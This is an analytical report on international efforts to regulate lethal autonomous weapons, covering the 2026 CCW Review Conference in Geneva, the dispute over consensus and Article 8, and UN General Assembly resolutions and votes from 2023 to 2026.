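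The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November under Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The United States and Russia began trying to weaken the 2028 proposal.

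Løvold describes how the majority's proposal changed over the last two days:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
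| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. This part of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, and Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, a Geneva group that favours a treaty. But the reports are plausible, because Russia had already told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions.

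The GGE now has until 2028 to draft the rules. Whether they will be legally binding depends on what the group recommends, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Since the GGE works by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for a treaty.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ministry had some reason to view the conference favourably, since its own ambassador chaired it. But the new mandate does go further than the old one, because the GGE now has to write an instrument after spending three years listing what one might contain.

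The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may also matter less than the change from "protocol" to "instrument". At Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the UN adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. Unlike the GGE, however, that committee knew it was writing a treaty.

### The dispute over consensus

Governments that prefer to stay in the CCW disagree about almost everything else. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing LAWS elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain considered it "uniquely suited" because it grounds the work in IHL and draws on military and technical expertise. China wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. In den Bosch argued that the Convention lets states with very different security concerns and technology deal with each other directly, and cited the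 September report as evidence.

The Geneva forum is attractive because it includes the states that build advanced AWS, and they will be more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ovink had told the Lords that regulation would have to be universal to work, which also favours a forum that includes the main military powers.

The critics reply that those powers use their place in the talks to block rules. In November, according to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes, nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, but a few opponents, including the United States, blocked this. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome called the negotiating framework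 itself into question. Austria was less hostile and wanted a protocol inside the CCW, but said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve anything.

The November decision supports the critics of consensus more than its defenders. Consensus kept Russia and the United States in the group, but there is little sign that three years of talks moved either towards binding rules, and the majority made most of the concessions. The veto can also work against the large military powers. In 2011 supporters of the treaty banning cluster munitions used it to stop a weaker CCW protocol that the United States favoured. States that want strong rules on LAWS may need the veto in 2028 if the alternative is a weak document that governments can cite as proof that the problem is solved.

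### The Article 8 route

The Convention allows a majority to start a negotiation. Under Article 8, any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one and invite all states, including those outside the Convention.

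A majority of the 128 parties is 65. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 that had said they supported negotiations, but some of them might not support a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. If six withheld their support, the request would fail.

Adopting a protocol might also be harder than convening the conference. Article 8 requires a new protocol to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore claim a veto over the protocol, even though they had none over convening the conference. Supporters could answer that the article does not mention consensus and that a conference can set its own rules of procedure. Opponents might also argue that LAWS are not a "category" of weapon, because autonomy is a feature many weapons can have. The breadth of the September characterisation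 would support that argument.

A protocol would need 20 states to accept it to take effect, and would bind only the states that did. A majority that won both arguments might therefore end up with roughly what it could get outside the CCW, where no state could claim a veto. Human Rights Watch had already called for a separate process modelled on earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated both treaties that way after the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Unlike a separate process, Article 8 would keep the new rules attached to a convention that Russia, China and the United States have joined, which would make it harder for them to dismiss the forum even if they declined the protocol.

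## The call for a treaty by 2026 and the General Assembly resolutions

António Guterres had for years called LAWS "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". In July 2023, in the New Agenda for Peace, he recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, a timeframe that Human Rights Watch (2023) called bold. He could only recommend this, since a Secretary-General cannot open treaty negotiations or make states join them.

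### What the treaty would prohibit

Guterres proposed a treaty with two tiers. In a 2024 report repeating the recommendation (United Nations), he said the treaty would prohibit LAWS that operate "without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance" with IHL, and regulate all other AWS. Four months before the brief, Ovink had described almost the same tiers to the Lords, but his only test for prohibition was whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.

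The extra test makes the recommendation ambiguous. Read strictly, "and" means the treaty would prohibit only weapons that fail both tests. Nobody controls an early Harpy after launch, but a commander could use it lawfully against a radar in empty country. It fails only the first test, so the treaty would merely regulate it. A drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but has a supervisor who can stop it, might fail only the second, so the treaty would merely regulate it too, although existing law already prohibits it. Guterres probably did not intend this odd result.

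The "and" could also join two separate groups of weapons, both prohibited. Harpy would then be illegal unless the limits that its operator sets before launch count as control. Or Guterres may have thought that a weapon outside human control can never comply with IHL, so the two tests amount to one. His other statements suggest that he wanted a broad ban. In the same 2024 report, he says that international law should ban machines with the power and discretion to take human lives, and he makes no exception for machines that could be used lawfully. He also calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", which is a third test.

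States also use different tests for which weapons to prohibit. According to the 2024 report, many support Ovink's version of the two tiers. Many also want to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control, which they list separately from weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Several would prohibit any weapon designed to target people directly. Some want to exempt anti-aircraft and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive and follow predictable rules. A government can therefore support "the two-tier approach" without having decided which weapons it would give up.

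### Resolution 78/241

That autumn Austria and a cross-regional group of states introduced what Stop Killer Robots (2024) describes as the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Draft disarmament resolutions are voted on first in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then in the full Assembly. The committee approved this draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Support fell mostly because ten fewer states took part in the December vote.

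Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the draft in committee. Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. It also objected to moving the issue out of the GGE, as it would again in 2026, and complained that the draft discussed only risks, arguing that autonomous weapons can be more effective than a human operator and reduce errors. Ovink had told the Lords that nobody had yet demonstrated a similar benefit. India objected more narrowly that parallel processes would duplicate the GGE's work.

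The states that abstained had different reasons. China thought a new discussion in the Assembly would do harm, and that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Iran objected that the draft did not clearly define its subject. Turkey said that LAWS without meaningful human control conflict with IHL, but existing law should be enough to deal with them. Israel warned against a parallel forum.

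Some supporters had the same worry. The United States voted in favour, but said it would not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the GGE. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also voted yes, but said they preferred the GGE or the CCW. South Africa supported the draft as a whole but abstained on the paragraph that asked Guterres for a report. The 152 votes in December therefore show support for discussing autonomous weapons, but are much weaker evidence of support for a treaty.

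In the resolution, the Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of states on the problems that LAWS raise and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report back within a year. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly put LAWS on the agenda for its next session but did not ask for negotiations.

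### The Secretary-General's report

To collect replies, UNODA sent a diplomatic note to every member and observer state on 1 February 2024. It wrote separately to the other groups named in the resolution. The replies that arrived by 25 May appear in the annexes to Guterres's report (A/79/88). UNODA said it would post later ones on its website.

The annexes contain 42 replies from individual member states and two joint ones. Together they come from 59 of the UN's 193 member states and the State of Palestine. One of the joint replies was a communiqué from a summit of Ibero-American leaders in March 2023, nine months before the resolution. The European Union, the ICRC and 28 civil society contributors also replied. No company did, although the resolution had invited industry to contribute and Ovink had wanted industry involved in any agreement.

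States agreed that international law applies to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for what these weapons do. Many stressed the importance of human control, but some doubted that "meaningful human control" was a useful idea or that a single standard could describe it. States also disagreed about whether a weapon needs AI to count as a LAWS, and whether the word "lethal" belongs in the name, since lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon.

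States disagreed mainly over whether new law was needed. Several wanted a treaty to clarify IHL or fill gaps in it, and some suggested that the treaty include regular reporting, monitoring and investigations of suspected violations. Several others thought IHL was already sufficient. States between these positions wanted a shared understanding of existing law first, or would accept a political declaration.

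The report does not show how many states held each view. It uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed", which suit an office that serves all the members, but readers have to search the annexes to find out who said what. The summary may also soften the tone. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* says that many governments and campaign groups had expressed frustration that the GGE had made no notable progress, while the report says that several states "expressed regret at the slow pace of progress".

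Guterres concluded that there was "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, and he repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The replies support his conclusion about human control better than his call for a treaty, because several states told him they saw no need for one. Guterres also urged CCW parties to finish the GGE's work quickly, asked other states to join the Convention, and suggested that the Assembly hold informal consultations.

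### Two more resolutions and a meeting in New York

States took up that last suggestion five months later. Resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024 mandated consultations in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described as the first talks to include all states. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. India had opposed the 2023 draft but did not vote against this one.

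Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). At least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. UNODA invited the GGE's chair to brief the officials. In remarks posted on UNODA's meetings site, Austria (2025) called the discussion a bridge between the Assembly and the work in Geneva.

The meeting covered subjects the GGE has mostly avoided. Algeria said removing human judgement from lethal decisions challenges the right to life, and El Salvador and Ireland also raised human rights. Delegates considered policing as well as war. The text the GGE agreed in September 2026 covers only IHL, so the Assembly may be the better place to discuss police use of these weapons.

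Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, saw agreement emerging on the two tiers but not on what makes a weapon autonomous or how to write human control into law. She considered it a problem that states were "not yet negotiating" (UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*).

At the time, Human Rights Watch said more than 120 countries supported calls for a treaty. In September 2026 it counted only 76 in favour of negotiations after the last GGE session. The two counts probably measure different things, because a government can call for a treaty in a speech, or sign a group statement, without being ready to start work on a particular text.

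Resolution 80/57 of 1 December 2025 was more cautious about the Assembly's own role. It called on CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations", which went a little beyond the GGE's mandate. But it only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". It neither arranged any nor requested a new report, which left UNODA with little to organise. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this a modest approach and expressed disappointment that the resolution did not launch negotiations.

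The sponsors also gave up a reference to international criminal law. Resolution 79/62 and the first draft of its successor, 80/57, listed it among the rules that apply to AWS, but the final text of 80/57 does not (United Nations). The omission suggests that some states were reluctant to draw attention to individual liability, one of Ovink's main concerns in the exchange with Lord Houghton. The omission does not change the law, because an Assembly resolution cannot exempt anyone from prosecution for war crimes.

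| Resolution | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on the views of states and others |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations open to every state |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | A call to complete the GGE's text with a view to negotiations |

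In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The figure probably comes from the First Committee, which votes some weeks before the full Assembly.

These majorities have barely changed in size, but the position of the United States may have changed. The First Committee approved the draft of 80/57 in November 2025. On the same day, it approved resolutions on military AI and on AI in nuclear command systems, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Two years earlier, the United States had at least voted for a discussion of LAWS.

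### The deadline passes

On 5 October 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on world leaders to open negotiations on a binding instrument and conclude them by 2026 (UN News (2023)). They wanted to prohibit, among other weapons, any AWS whose effects nobody can predict. This criterion is clearer than the brief's two tests and closer to Ovink's concern about testing, although states would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

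They appealed again in August 2026, a few days before the last GGE session, and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). In a paper that month, the ICRC (2026) explained that the aim was to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and keep conflicts under human control, not to ban all autonomous weapons.

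In a video message to the CCW Review Conference in November, Guterres urged states to "move towards" negotiating a binding instrument, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). This was less than he had asked for before, but the conference still did not agree to it.

States missed the 2026 deadline for a treaty and had not begun to negotiate one. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but the 2023 appeal and the 2024 report both set it as the deadline for finishing them, so states were further behind than the article implies. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads UNODA, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Ovink and other UN officials have been able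 to quote Guterres in favour of a ban, but he leaves office at the end of the year and his successor may speak about the issue differently.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The Assembly meets half of Ovink's requirement that rules be universal, because it includes the roughly one-third of UN members outside the CCW, including Iran, which exports attack drones. Sierra Leone's foreign minister argued in May 2025 that every state should help write the rules because the risks are global.

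But Russia and the United States could take part in the talks and then stay out of the treaty. The countries most likely to join build few or no advanced AWS. Poland made a related point in 2023, saying that other forums often lack the CCW's technical and diplomatic capacity and do not balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity.

The precedents are mixed. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

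Supporters of a treaty without the major powers reply that it can set a norm, which may influence states that never sign. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions provide some evidence. India has not joined the mine ban, but told the First Committee in 2023 that it observes a moratorium on exporting such mines. Singapore, which is outside both treaties, stopped exporting some mines in 1996, extended the moratorium to all mines in 1998, and stopped exporting cluster munitions in 2008. The 1996 moratorium came before the mine ban existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The later steps coincided with the treaties or followed soon after, which fits the argument better.

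An export moratorium is a fairly small concession, since a state can keep the weapons for its own use. Norms also weaken when governments feel threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty.

A norm against AWS would probably be harder to maintain than a norm against mines. Investigators can dig up and identify a mine, but they may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone whether a person chose its last target. The military value of drones is also growing. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that, according to US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, drones accounted for most of a year's casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones have had human pilots, but armies that depend on them have strong reason to want versions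 that keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

A better argument for acting early is that governments may find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces rely on it. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. A treaty could also require its members to control exports, which would make it somewhat harder for armed groups to obtain AWS. China's absence might weaken export controls more than Russia's or America's, because Chinese companies make most of the world's hobby drones.

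On balance, an Assembly treaty would be worth more than its critics suggest, but would fall well short of what Ovink described. It could establish which weapons most countries consider unacceptable and control what those countries' companies sell. It would do little, at least for some years, to restrain the armed forces that most worry its supporters.

A treaty negotiated under the General Assembly also has an advantage over one negotiated outside the UN. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan all told the First Committee that they object to the cluster munitions ban partly because states made it outside the UN framework. They could not raise that objection to an Assembly treaty, though some would find others. Cuba and Iran, for example, still complain that states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty without consensus.

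States also have options short of a treaty. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh more possibilities than they mention in the UN debate, where the choice can seem to be between negotiating a binding instrument and doing nothing. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by one of the SIPRI researchers, lists political commitments and continued dialogue among the alternatives. The major powers might accept a political commitment more readily than a treaty, but they could also abandon it more easily.

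Supporters of a treaty may not decide soon whether to pursue it outside the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He compared this with the "Oslo Process", the Norwegian-led talks that produced the cluster munitions ban. In his view, whether these states leave depends on what the GGE achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority has the political will to act.
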